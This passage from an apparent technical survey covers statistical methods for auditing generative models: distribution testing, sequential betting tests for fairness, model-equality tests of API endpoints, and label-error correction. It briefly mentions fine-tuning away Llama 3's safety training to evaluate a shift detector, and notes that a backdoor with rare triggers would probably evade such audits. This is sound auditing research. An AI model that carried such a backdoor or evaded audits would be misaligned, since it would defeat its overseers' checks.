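Some requirements involve thousands of possible outcomes, rather than the two or three labels used for gender. Suppose a model must produce random four-digit PINs, with each of the $k$ = 10,000 possibilities equally likely. Estimating every share, so that the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Testing whether the distribution is uniform takes far fewer. According to the bounds collected in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026), on the order of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to tell a uniform distribution from any distribution at least $\varepsilon$ away, and no method can do substantially better. ("Equivalence testing" means testing whether two unknown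 distributions are the same, which the next section calls two-sample testing.) For $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, ignoring constant factors, estimating the shares takes 160,000 PINs and testing for uniformity takes 1,600.

Testing is cheaper because the tester can count collisions, meaning pairs of samples that are the same PIN. If PIN $i$ has probability $p_i$, two independent samples match with probability

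$$\sum_i p_i^2 = \frac1k+\sum_i\left(p_i-\frac1k\right)^2 \ge \frac{1+4\varepsilon^2}{k},$$

where the inequality holds for any distribution at least $\varepsilon$ from uniform. The uniform distribution has the fewest collisions, and uneven ones have more. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so about 140 PINs are enough to expect one collision among 10,000 possibilities. (This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.)

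A sample of 2,000 PINs contains about two million pairs. A uniform model produces 200 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A model that makes half of the PINs three times as likely as the other half is 0.25 from uniform and produces 250 on average. A tester who sets the threshold at 225 collisions will misjudge the uniform model about 4% of the time and the uneven one about 6%. The tester can tell that the model is uneven but has little idea which PINs it favours, because 82% of possible PINs will not have appeared in the sample.

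Testing against an uneven target, known as identity testing, takes about as many samples as testing for uniformity. If the target gives one name three times the share of another, the tester can randomly assign each of the first name's samples to one of three categories, then test for uniformity.

### The price of tolerance

A collision test distinguishes a perfectly uniform model from one that is at least $\varepsilon$ away from uniform, but it has no guarantee for models in between. This is a problem because no real model is perfectly uniform, and a useful requirement allows small deviations.

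Counting collisions is a poor way to measure such deviations. A model that produces 1234 5% of the time and is otherwise uniform is 0.05 away from uniform, but it has 26 times as many collisions as a uniform model. A model that never produces half of the PINs and is uniform over the rest is 0.5 away, but it has only twice as many. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first model should pass and the second should fail, but any limit on collisions high enough to pass the first would also pass the second.

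Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025) note in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* that estimating a distribution's distance from uniform over $k$ categories takes on the order of $k/\log k$ samples, almost as many as learning the whole distribution. For a million categories, that is about 72,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for testing exact uniformity, ignoring constants and the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

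With few categories, allowing for tolerance adds relatively few samples, because the tester can estimate every share. Five age bands with an error of 0.05 require on the order of 5/0.05², or 2,000, samples. For whole texts, even a test of exact equality would take too many samples, because the number needed grows with the square root of the number of possible texts. That square root is $10^{500}$ for the $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens, and ten billion even for texts of four tokens. A test of raw text would also need a target probability for every possible text, which nobody could write down.

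Labels make the problem manageable by grouping texts into a few categories. The distance between two models' label distributions is never larger than the distance between their text distributions, so if the label distributions differ, the models differ too. Models with matching label distributions can still differ in ways the attribute function doesn't measure. For example, a model could pass the lawyer requirement while naming every female lawyer Elara.

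### Choosing where to sample

These sample counts apply to a tester who can only request another output. In conditional sampling, the tester names a set of outputs and receives a random one from that set, with the model's relative probabilities unchanged. For PINs, the tester could ask for samples restricted to 4821 and 7730. A uniform model would return each PIN half of the time. If one PIN were in the favoured half of the uneven model above and the other in the unfavoured half, the split would be 75 to 25, and about 40 samples would usually reveal it. A random pair has one PIN in each half about half of the time, whether there are 10,000 PINs or ten billion.

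The advantage extends beyond this easy example. Uniformity and identity testing take about $1/\varepsilon^2$ conditional samples, up to logarithmic factors in $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of categories $k$. To achieve this, the tester has to choose some of the sets after seeing earlier results. Kamath shows that if the tester must fix all the sets in advance, about $(\log k)/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough. Conditional sampling also makes tolerance practical. Adar and colleagues cite a method that estimates the distance to a known target with about $1/\varepsilon^4$ conditional samples, also regardless of $k$.

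With a language model, a tester can often fix the start of a text and let the model continue. This gives a true conditional sample from all texts that begin that way, but it doesn't work for arbitrary sets of texts. For example, no opening restricts the model to two particular stories, or to all stories with a female lawyer. To sample from such a set, the tester has to generate stories and discard those outside it. With Gemma, this takes about 5.6 generated stories for each one with a female lawyer.

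Adar (2026), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, worked out how many samples it takes to estimate a string's probability when the tester can fix the start. The tester estimates the probability of each bit given the bits before it, then multiplies the estimates. For the product to be accurate to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, each of the $n$ estimates needs roughly $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ in total, and Adar proves that no method can do substantially better. A text of 200 tokens has about 3,300 bits, so estimating its probability to within 10% would take around a billion samples, which is far fewer than $10^{500}$ but still too many for a single text.

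None of this estimation is necessary if the tester can see the model's next-token probabilities. Multiplying them gives the exact probability of a text, and the model calculates all of them in one pass over the text. The distance between two models $p$ and $q$ then becomes an ordinary average over texts sampled from $p$:

$$D_{TV}(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)\right].$$

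Every term is between 0 and 1, so we can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded numbers whatever their distribution. It gives a sample size of $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 texts, no matter how long they are. The method suits comparisons between two versions of a model, where both sets of probabilities are available. It does not give the share of female lawyers, because that share is a sum over an enormous number of stories.

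### Adding up probabilities in a token tree

Several groups have tried to calculate such sums directly. They start from the prompt, compute the model's probability for every possible next token, extend the text with each likely token, and repeat. This builds a tree of partial texts, where the probability of each branch is the product of the token probabilities along it.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) pass such a tree to a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a Markov chain. To keep the tree small, they follow only the most likely tokens at each step, for example until they have 15 tokens or the tokens account for 80% of the probability. For the opening "The player won because", they found a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B would use mostly male terms within five tokens, and a 0.30% probability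 that it would use mostly female terms. These figures are exact for the reduced tree but only lower bounds for the model itself. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep only 33%, and the other 67% could favour either gender.

Wadhwa and colleagues account for the missing part with a program that, at every step, divides the total probability among complete responses that meet a criterion, complete responses that violate it, and unfinished branches. The true probability of meeting the criterion is at least the share that already meets it, and at most that share plus the unfinished share. For the lawyers, a range of 46% to 53% would settle the matter with no sampling error. The program always expands the most likely unfinished branch, and they prove that no other order resolves all texts above a given probability with fewer calls to the model.

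Texts below that probability can still have a large combined probability. On a toxicity task with responses of up to 32 tokens, the range averaged 22 to 39 percentage points wide, depending on the model, even though the program tried to resolve every branch with a probability above 0.1%. That is too wide for a tolerance of 5 points either way, but it often sufficed for Wadhwa and colleagues' goal of finding prompts that produce toxic text more than 10% of the time.

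They report that the program identified up to 7.6 times as many such prompts as a verifier based on sampling. But that verifier only adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, so repeated responses add no information. Estimating the rate from the share of sampled responses that are toxic would work much better. If a prompt produces toxic text 70% of the time, ten responses will typically include about seven toxic ones. A prompt with a true rate of 10% would produce seven or more in only about one in 100,000 sets of ten. Ten responses take at most 320 calls to the model, while the program used about 450 to 600 per prompt for four of the five models. The calculated range is still preferable where even a small chance of error is unacceptable.

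Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, also calculate guaranteed ranges and then count the inputs that meet a threshold. Their main example is a small model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. The steps must come in a certain order with a probability of at least 90%. A version trained on 10% of the possible parts gave the right plan for 99.7% of the test parts when it always chose the most likely token, but Spieker and colleagues could verify the ordering requirement for only 25.2% of them. They could verify it for 97.1% of the test parts with the version trained on 30% of the possible parts, and for all of them with versions trained on 50% or more. These counts use the lower end of each range, so the true fractions could be higher.

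| | Gross and colleagues | Wadhwa and colleagues | Spieker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT and five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | A four-layer model with 53 tokens, and a molecule generator with 87 million parameters |
| Longest output | 10 tokens | 32 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Unexplored probability | Left out of the result | Included in the upper limit | Included in the upper limit |
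| Time per prompt | 2 seconds to 13 hours | About 2 minutes | Under a second for parts, about 9 minutes for molecules |

All three methods need the model's next-token probabilities, so a tester who can only send prompts to a commercial service cannot use them. They also work best on models with little variety. The best-trained planning model had so few plausible continuations that its tree averaged 18 states, compared with 934 for the worst-trained one and 13,150 for the molecule generator. Many distributional requirements exist because developers want variety, but more varied outputs leave more of the probability in unexplored branches.

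The lawyer requirement is a relatively favourable case because the label usually depends on the first sentence and the start of the second, so the program could stop following a branch there instead of completing all 200 tokens. For longer outputs, a tester can combine sampling with calculating a range. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the long chains of reasoning that some models write before they answer, and calculated a range only for the short answer that followed each chain. Sampling error in the result then comes only from the chains.

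### Replacing the model with an automaton

If a simple machine produced the same distribution as a language model, a tester could analyse the machine instead. One candidate is a weighted automaton, which has a finite number of states and a weight on each transition. It gives each string a probability by multiplying the weights along every path that produces the string, then adding the products.

*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) shows how to test whether an unknown source of strings matches a known automaton of this kind. There are infinitely many strings, but very long ones have a tiny total probability under the automaton, so the tester can ignore them and apply an ordinary identity test to the $k$ strings that remain. The tester needs only samples, so the source can be a black box. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is on the order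 of $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2 + k/\log k$, where the second term comes from requiring the test to be tolerant. For DNA sequences of up to ten letters, $k$ is about 1.4 million and $k/\log k$ is about 99,000. For texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, $k/\log k$ is about $3\times10^{13}$.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose extracting the automaton from the language model itself. They rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary. They then fill in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each cell holds the network's output for that pair. If the table has rank $r$, meaning that all its rows are combinations of $r$ of them, an automaton with $r$ states reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise,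 a standard matrix decomposition gives an approximation.

The method is far from practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of up to two tokens already give a table with $10^{20}$ entries, and the paper says that such computational demands prevented experiments on real transformers. The rewriting step is also limited. The recurrent network uses information from the last token of the text from the start, so it reproduces the transformer's calculation for one position at a time and not for a text that is still being written. The paper also describes a test that accepts any distance below a threshold and rejects any distance above it. No test can do this reliably from a finite sample when the distance is very close to the threshold, and the standard test it relies on separates distances below a third of the threshold from distances above the threshold.

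### A formal language for nested requirements

Some requirements combine several kinds of calculation, such as "for the worst profession, the average deviation from parity is at most 5 points". Ahmadian and Torfah extend the hyperproperties of Clarkson and Schneider with a logic for writing such requirements as formulas that combine averages, maxima and minima over executions of a system. In one of their examples, an attacker guesses a password, and the formula averages each guess's success rate over all users, then takes the maximum over all guesses. The probability that two stories share a character's name would be written as an average within an average.

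The program checks the formulas by sampling, so it doesn't need access to the system's internals. It uses Hoeffding's inequality for averages, and for maxima it fits a standard curve to the largest values seen and extrapolates to the highest possible one. The guarantee is weaker for maxima because it depends on how well the curve fits unobserved values.

Nesting multiplies the number of samples needed, because every sample in the outer calculation needs its own set of inner samples. Ahmadian and Torfah's experiments, which simulate security systems, used between 134,000 and 341 million samples. For passwords drawn from a trillion possibilities, 37 million samples gave an estimated success rate of 5.2% for the best guess, when the true rate was 5.0%. The largest run took only 23 minutes because each sample was a quick simulation. A language model would have to write 68 billion tokens to produce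 341 million stories of 200 tokens each.

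## Auditing a deployed model continuously and comparing versions

The tests in the previous section fix the number of stories in advance. An auditor of a live service would rather check results as they arrive and stop once they are clear, but this raises the false alarm rate of an ordinary significance test. If the auditor checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, a balanced model fails a 5% test about 14% of the time. With ten checks, it fails about 19% of the time. A lopsided count can occur by chance at any check, and an auditor who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

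### Betting against a claim of balance

Testing by betting avoids this problem. Suppose a developer claims that exactly half of a model's lawyers are female. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets on the gender of each lawyer before reading the story, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. An auditor who suspects a share of 18% can bet so that a female lawyer multiplies the money by 0.18/0.50 = 0.36 and a male one multiplies it by 0.82/0.50 = 1.64. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money. After $n$ stories, $k$ of them with a female lawyer, the auditor's wealth is

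$$W_n = 0.36^{\,k}\times 1.64^{\,n-k}.$$

If the claim is true, the probability that the auditor's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, a result known as Ville's inequality. For example, if an auditor who plans to stop at 20 got there more than one time in 20, the average final wealth would exceed the initial 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Rejecting the claim at a wealth of 20 is therefore a test at the 5% level, however often the auditor looks. A running score whose average is at most 1 under a hypothesis, no matter when the tester stops, is called an e-process.

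If the claim is false, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by the KL divergence between the true share and the claimed one with each story. If the true share is 18%, this growth is 0.18 ln 0.36 + 0.82 ln 1.64, or about 0.222 per story. The auditor can reject the claim once the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 14 stories. If the true share is 45%, the best multipliers are 0.9 and 1.1, the growth is 0.005 per story, and the auditor needs about 600 stories.

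These are averages, and individual audits vary widely. At a true share of 45%, the betting auditor has about an 86% chance of reaching 20 within 1,050 stories. A fixed-size test with 1,050 stories has a 90% chance of catching the same model, so betting gives up little power and usually finishes much earlier.

Certifying that the model is within 5 points of parity requires an equivalence test, as it does with a fixed sample size. The auditor bets separately against a share of 45% or less and a share of 55% or more, and must win both bets. For a perfectly balanced model, each bet takes about 600 stories on average to win, and the audit ends when the slower one is won.

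### Choosing the bets

The figures of 14 and 600 assume that the auditor knows the true share and bets on it. In practice the auditor has to learn it, and Ville's inequality holds for any betting rule that uses only earlier stories. One simple rule is to bet on the share observed so far, counting one imaginary story of each gender. The first bet is then on 50%, which leaves the wealth unchanged. If the first lawyer is male, the estimated female share falls to a third, so the next story multiplies the wealth by 0.67 if its lawyer is female and by 1.33 if male. With this rule, rejection takes roughly 20 stories if the true share is 18%. If the true share is 45%, it takes about twice as many stories as with the best bet.

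Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, brought the method to fairness audits. They audited models that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will default, and tested whether the average output is the same for two groups. After each pair of outputs, $Y^0$ from one group and $Y^1$ from the other, the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda_t\,(Y^0_t-Y^1_t).$$

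The stake $\lambda_t$ starts at zero. After every pair, the Online Newton Step algorithm moves it towards values that would have earned more on the results so far. If the true gap between the groups is $\Delta$, the test needs, on average, at most on the order of $\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$ pairs to reject, so halving the gap roughly quadruples this bound.

They compared betting with a fixed-size test repeated on each new batch of data. Without correction for the repeats, the fixed-size test occasionally caught unfair models sooner, but only at settings where it also raised false alarms for more than half of the fair ones. Halving the permitted error with each batch reduced the false alarms but made the test slower than betting.

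The method also allows for a tolerance. The auditor splits the money between two opposite bets and subtracts the tolerance from the gap in each, so that only a gap larger than the tolerance makes money. Because each bet starts with half the money, one of them has to grow by a factor of 40 instead of 20. For Gemma's lawyers, with a tolerance of 5 points, the best bet takes about 23 stories.

### Searching for weak spots

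An auditor with a small budget will want to look where problems seem likely and choose each prompt based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can establish. They define a failure as a group of inputs that is common enough to matter (at least 5% of all inputs in their experiments) and has an average score below a threshold. For example, if a story scores 1 for a female character and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 45%, a failure is a common kind of prompt for which fewer than 45% of stories have a female character.

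The audit then tests two hypotheses at once. The model's hypothesis is that no failure exists, and the auditor's is that the auditor's search will find one within a budget of $m$ observations. Low scores add to a bet against the model's hypothesis, which the auditor can reject at any time. High scores after the budget runs out add to a bet against the auditor's hypothesis, and the model passes if that hypothesis is rejected. The auditor's hypothesis can't be usefully tested before then, because the search might still succeed.

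Passing an audit shows only that the search found no failure. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look could detect the problem after 15 to 25 observations, but auditors who sampled evenly across known subjects often missed it, and the system passed. A pass is evidence that no failure exists only if the search would eventually find any existing failure, and even then only as the search budget grows.

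They also audited a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in the worst of 28 categories. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

### Getting more from each query

The number of queries an audit needs also depends on how much of the model's output the auditor can see. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the rates at which men and women were predicted to be high earners. On Californian census data, one model had a gap of 9.2 points. Auditors who saw only its yes-or-no predictions needed 2,349 queries on average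 to find the violation, and those who saw its logits (the raw scores behind the predictions) needed 708. On another dataset, where the gap was 17.2 points, they needed 191 and 77 queries respectively.

However, auditors who use logits test for a gap in average logits, which is not the gap that the requirement limits. The audits were also unreliable when a model's gap was near the tolerance. In another audit, Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured how often each model correctly identified high earners. For two models with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, auditors who saw only predictions reached no conclusion in 80% and 70% of runs, respectively. The method takes its stopping thresholds from a simpler test, so unlike the betting methods, it does not guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms.

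Auditors can also save queries by choosing more informative ones. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks cases, for example how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones. They train two small language models to reproduce every score the audited model has given so far, one while making the gap as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the audited model on the inputs where the two disagree most, and repeats the process until their gaps are close together.

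For a toxicity classifier that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately given a large bias, this took 144 queries to bring the average error down to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The difference was smaller when they audited OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1-mini on guessing people's professions from biographies. Reaching the same error took 340 queries compared with 1,748, and reaching an error of 0.05 took 148 compared with 212.

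The range between the two gaps is trustworthy only if the small models can imitate the audited model. The method also relies on each input having a fixed score. A story generator returns a different story each time, so selecting prompts carefully could reduce the number of prompts but not the number of stories needed for each.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When a developer updates a model that has already passed an audit, the auditor may only need to know whether its behaviour has changed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting for this too. They send each prompt to both versions and score the replies, for example for toxicity. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier replies to tell the versions apart, places the next bet. If the old version's reply scores $b$ and the new one's scores $b'$,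 the wealth is multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ limits the average difference any such network could find. If the change is within this tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which never exceeds $e^\epsilon$, so the auditor can't expect to make money.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and compared Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with ten copies they had fine-tuned to remove its safety training. Using up to 2,000 samples, they detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. To set a realistic tolerance, they measured how much the model's toxicity scores changed when they varied only its sampling settings. With that tolerance and 4,000 samples, they detected all five copies they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. They warn that the test will probably miss a backdoor,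 which changes the output only for rare trigger prompts.

### Model Equality Testing

A two-sample test on whole outputs is more general than a test of toxicity scores, because it compares two sampling distributions without requiring the auditor to choose an attribute. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one to check whether companies that offer an open model really serve the published version. It has five steps:

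1. Choose the prompts. Their main set had 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, each with a request to continue the text.
2. Collect about ten completions per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the service.
3. Measure the similarity of every pair of completions for the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. A similarity measure of this kind is called a string kernel.
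4. Add the average similarity within the trusted set to the average within the service's set, and subtract twice the average between the sets. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Shuffle the completions between the two sets many times and recalculate the discrepancy. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the distributions differ. (With a trusted copy, the auditor can instead set the threshold by repeatedly comparing the copy with itself.)

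The lawyer stories illustrate the fourth step. Suppose two stories have a similarity of 1 if the lawyers' genders match and 0 otherwise. Two stories from a balanced model match 50% of the time, and two from Gemma match 70.5% of the time ($0.18^2+0.82^2$). A story from the balanced model and one from Gemma also match 50% of the time. The discrepancy is therefore 0.50 + 0.705 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.205. It would be zero if the two models had the same gender shares.

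Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had watermarked or quantized, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. With ten samples per prompt, it detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

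A detected difference does not mean that a service violates any requirement. The test can also miss a difference, even when samples are large. The string kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot distinguish two models that match at every position but combine the tokens differently. Suppose one model always gives a lawyer and a judge opposite genders, and another always gives them the same gender. If the texts are otherwise identical and each gender is equally common in each role, the discrepancy is zero.

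### Rank tests and changes to the prompt

A dishonest company could recognise an auditor's repeated prompts and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt to the service only once, and use prompts from real conversations. They generate 100 replies to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model. To score each reply, including the service's, they take the logarithm of each token's position in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, and average the results. They find where the service's reply ranks among the 100 by this score. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. They check this with the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for uniformity.

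With 100 prompts, this rank test usually outperformed Gao and colleagues' test when the service sent only some of its traffic to a substitute model. Averaged over all possible proportions of substituted traffic, it detected a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Gao and colleagues' test. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit version, which is closer to the original. On one commercial service, the string kernel flagged a version of Mistral every time, but only because each reply was missing a space at the start. The rank test rarely flagged it. Both the rank test and the check against published weights require a trusted copy of the model, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model.

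The same approach can show whether a change to the prompt affects the output. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, generate replies to the original and altered prompts and use another model to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare how similar the replies to the original prompt are to each other with how similar they are to the replies to the altered prompt, and set the threshold for a significant difference by shuffling the replies. A negative result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning by this measure.

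The test can miss a change because it doesn't compare the altered replies with each other. Suppose the similarity measure detects only the lawyer's gender, and the lawyer is a woman in half the stories from the original prompt and 18% of those from the altered one. Two original stories match 50% of the time, and so do an original and an altered story, so the test detects no change. If the prompts are swapped, the rates are 70.5% and 50%, and the test detects the change. Real measures of meaning capture much more than gender, but an auditor concerned about the share of each label should run the comparison in both directions or count the labels directly.

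### Checking a single output by fixing the seed

All of these tests accept any service whose outputs have the right frequencies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead has the service use a random seed that the auditor knows. The seed determines the random numbers used in sampling, so an auditor with the same weights can recalculate each token. For an honest service, more than 98% of tokens match. The rest differ because of small rounding errors, which can also make a service's outputs vary for the same prompt at a temperature of 0. The paper cites a test in which 1,000 greedy runs of one model on the same prompt gave 80 different outputs.

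With a shared seed, 300 tokens are enough to identify a 4-bit version almost perfectly. One long output can therefore be good evidence that the service ran the agreed model with the agreed settings. The auditor still has to measure the share of female lawyers separately.

### Unrepresentative prompts and results that expire

An outside auditor seldom knows what users ask. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that an audit can overestimate or underestimate the disparity between groups if its queries do not represent the people the model serves. It proposes that several auditors, each with queries from a different population, combine their totals. This helps only if their queries together represent the service's users.

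If the auditor knows how usage differs from the audit, Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of cases the audit undersamples. But if one kind is four times as common in use as in the audit, their bound on the average number of queries rises roughly sixteenfold. Weighting can't account for a kind of prompt the auditor never sends, and usually only the company has the records needed to calculate the weights.

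Results also become outdated when the model or its settings change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. None of the companies they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The settings matter as much as the weights. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a user's message.

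Hourly monitoring of this kind costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. It was also better at detecting small changes that Chauvin and colleagues made to five open models. It works only on endpoints that return token probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach on one large marketplace. Because it doesn't show whether a change affects the share of female lawyers, they suggest using it as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller test.

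## Measuring how groups are represented across outputs

To check the share of lawyers in a model's stories who are women, a tester chooses prompts, draws samples, labels each output, corrects for labelling mistakes and compares the result with the target. The prompts and the labels can introduce larger errors than the sampling.

### Neutral prompts

A neutral prompt leaves out the attribute the tester wants to count. Neutral wordings that look interchangeable can give very different results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested four wordings of a request for a photorealistic image of a person on two commercial models, with 400 images per wording and model. A face-analysis program labelled the main person in each image. The table gives the percentage labelled as men.

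| Wording | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images, the standard error is at most 2.5 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. An auditor who tried only the prompt "someone" would conclude that OpenAI's model draws more women than men, while one who tried only "a human being" would conclude that it almost never draws women. Pooling the two models gives 38.5% men, which is closer to parity than either model's own figure.

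Measuring how a prompt's wording affects the share of men in generated images takes many images per wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested five wordings for each of 20 occupations on four versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion. The share of men varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the version. But the study generated only 20 images per wording. With a true share of 77%, the share measured from 20 images has a standard deviation of about 9 points from chance alone, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording could be noise.

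### Correcting for labelling mistakes

Suppose a classifier recognises a female character with probability $q_1$ and a male one with probability $q_0$. If the true female share is $\theta$, the share that the classifier reports is, on average,

$$m = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

With a true share of 20% and a classifier that is 97% accurate on both groups, this is 0.97 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.218, or 21.8%. The men outnumber the women four to one, so more men end up with the wrong label than women. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction

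$$\theta = \frac{m+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

which turns 21.8% back into 20%. Statisticians know it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests.

If the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, its mistakes pull every share towards one half, so a lopsided model looks slightly more balanced than it is. Unequal accuracy can cause a larger error. Suppose the classifier correctly classifies 99% of women and 95% of men. A model whose lawyers are 45% female, at the edge of the tolerance, would then appear to have 47.3%. It would pass the 1,080-story equivalence test about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

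Classifier errors distort the measured shares of small groups most. A 97% accurate classifier puts about 3% of characters in a group that never appears. If the group's true share is 1%, the classifier puts 3.9% of characters in it, and three-quarters of those do not belong there.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung measured the size of these errors in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023). They paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two generative adversarial networks (GANs, an older kind of image generator), and treated the share of faces given each label as the true share. On faces from one of the GANs, StyleGAN2, a gender classifier that was about 97% accurate gave a share that was off by 4.98% of the true value. If the true share were 60%, that would be an error of about 3 percentage points. Other combinations of GAN, classifier and attribute gave errors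 of up to 17.13%.

CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) averages the classifier's estimates of each group's share over batches of 400 images, then corrects the average using the classifier's accuracy on each group, measured on its validation data. It also gives a confidence interval. On the StyleGAN2 faces it reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62%.

Teo and colleagues point out that three earlier papers had reported fairness gains of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the 4.98% error. The gains could still be real. If a classifier makes the same kinds of mistake on both models' outputs, most of its bias cancels in the comparison, and a 97% accurate classifier understates the true difference by only 6%. The bias doesn't cancel if the new training method also makes faces easier or harder to classify. A tester can check for this only by labelling some of the faces by hand.

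### When a language model does the labelling

Language models now do much of this labelling, and testers rarely know their error rates in advance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, have people label a smaller calibration set, estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from it, and apply the same correction. The variance of the corrected share is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0}+\frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}\right],$$

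where $n$ is the number of outputs that the judge labels, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of male and female characters in the calibration set. Only the first term shrinks as the model generates more stories. To test a balanced model against the 5-point tolerance with 90% power, a tester therefore needs about 140 hand-labelled stories if the judge is 97% accurate, and about 610 if it is 90% accurate, even with unlimited machine labels. Labelling everything by hand would take 1,080. Lee and colleagues save some of this work by starting with about ten examples of each label, then collecting more of whichever label contributes more to the uncertainty.

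In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which measures the error in the judge's share on the hand-labelled set and subtracts it from the judge's share in the full sample. They prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance if the hand-labelled outputs are a random subset. In the lawyer example, it would need about 9% fewer hand labels for the 97% accurate judge and 29% fewer for the 90% accurate one.

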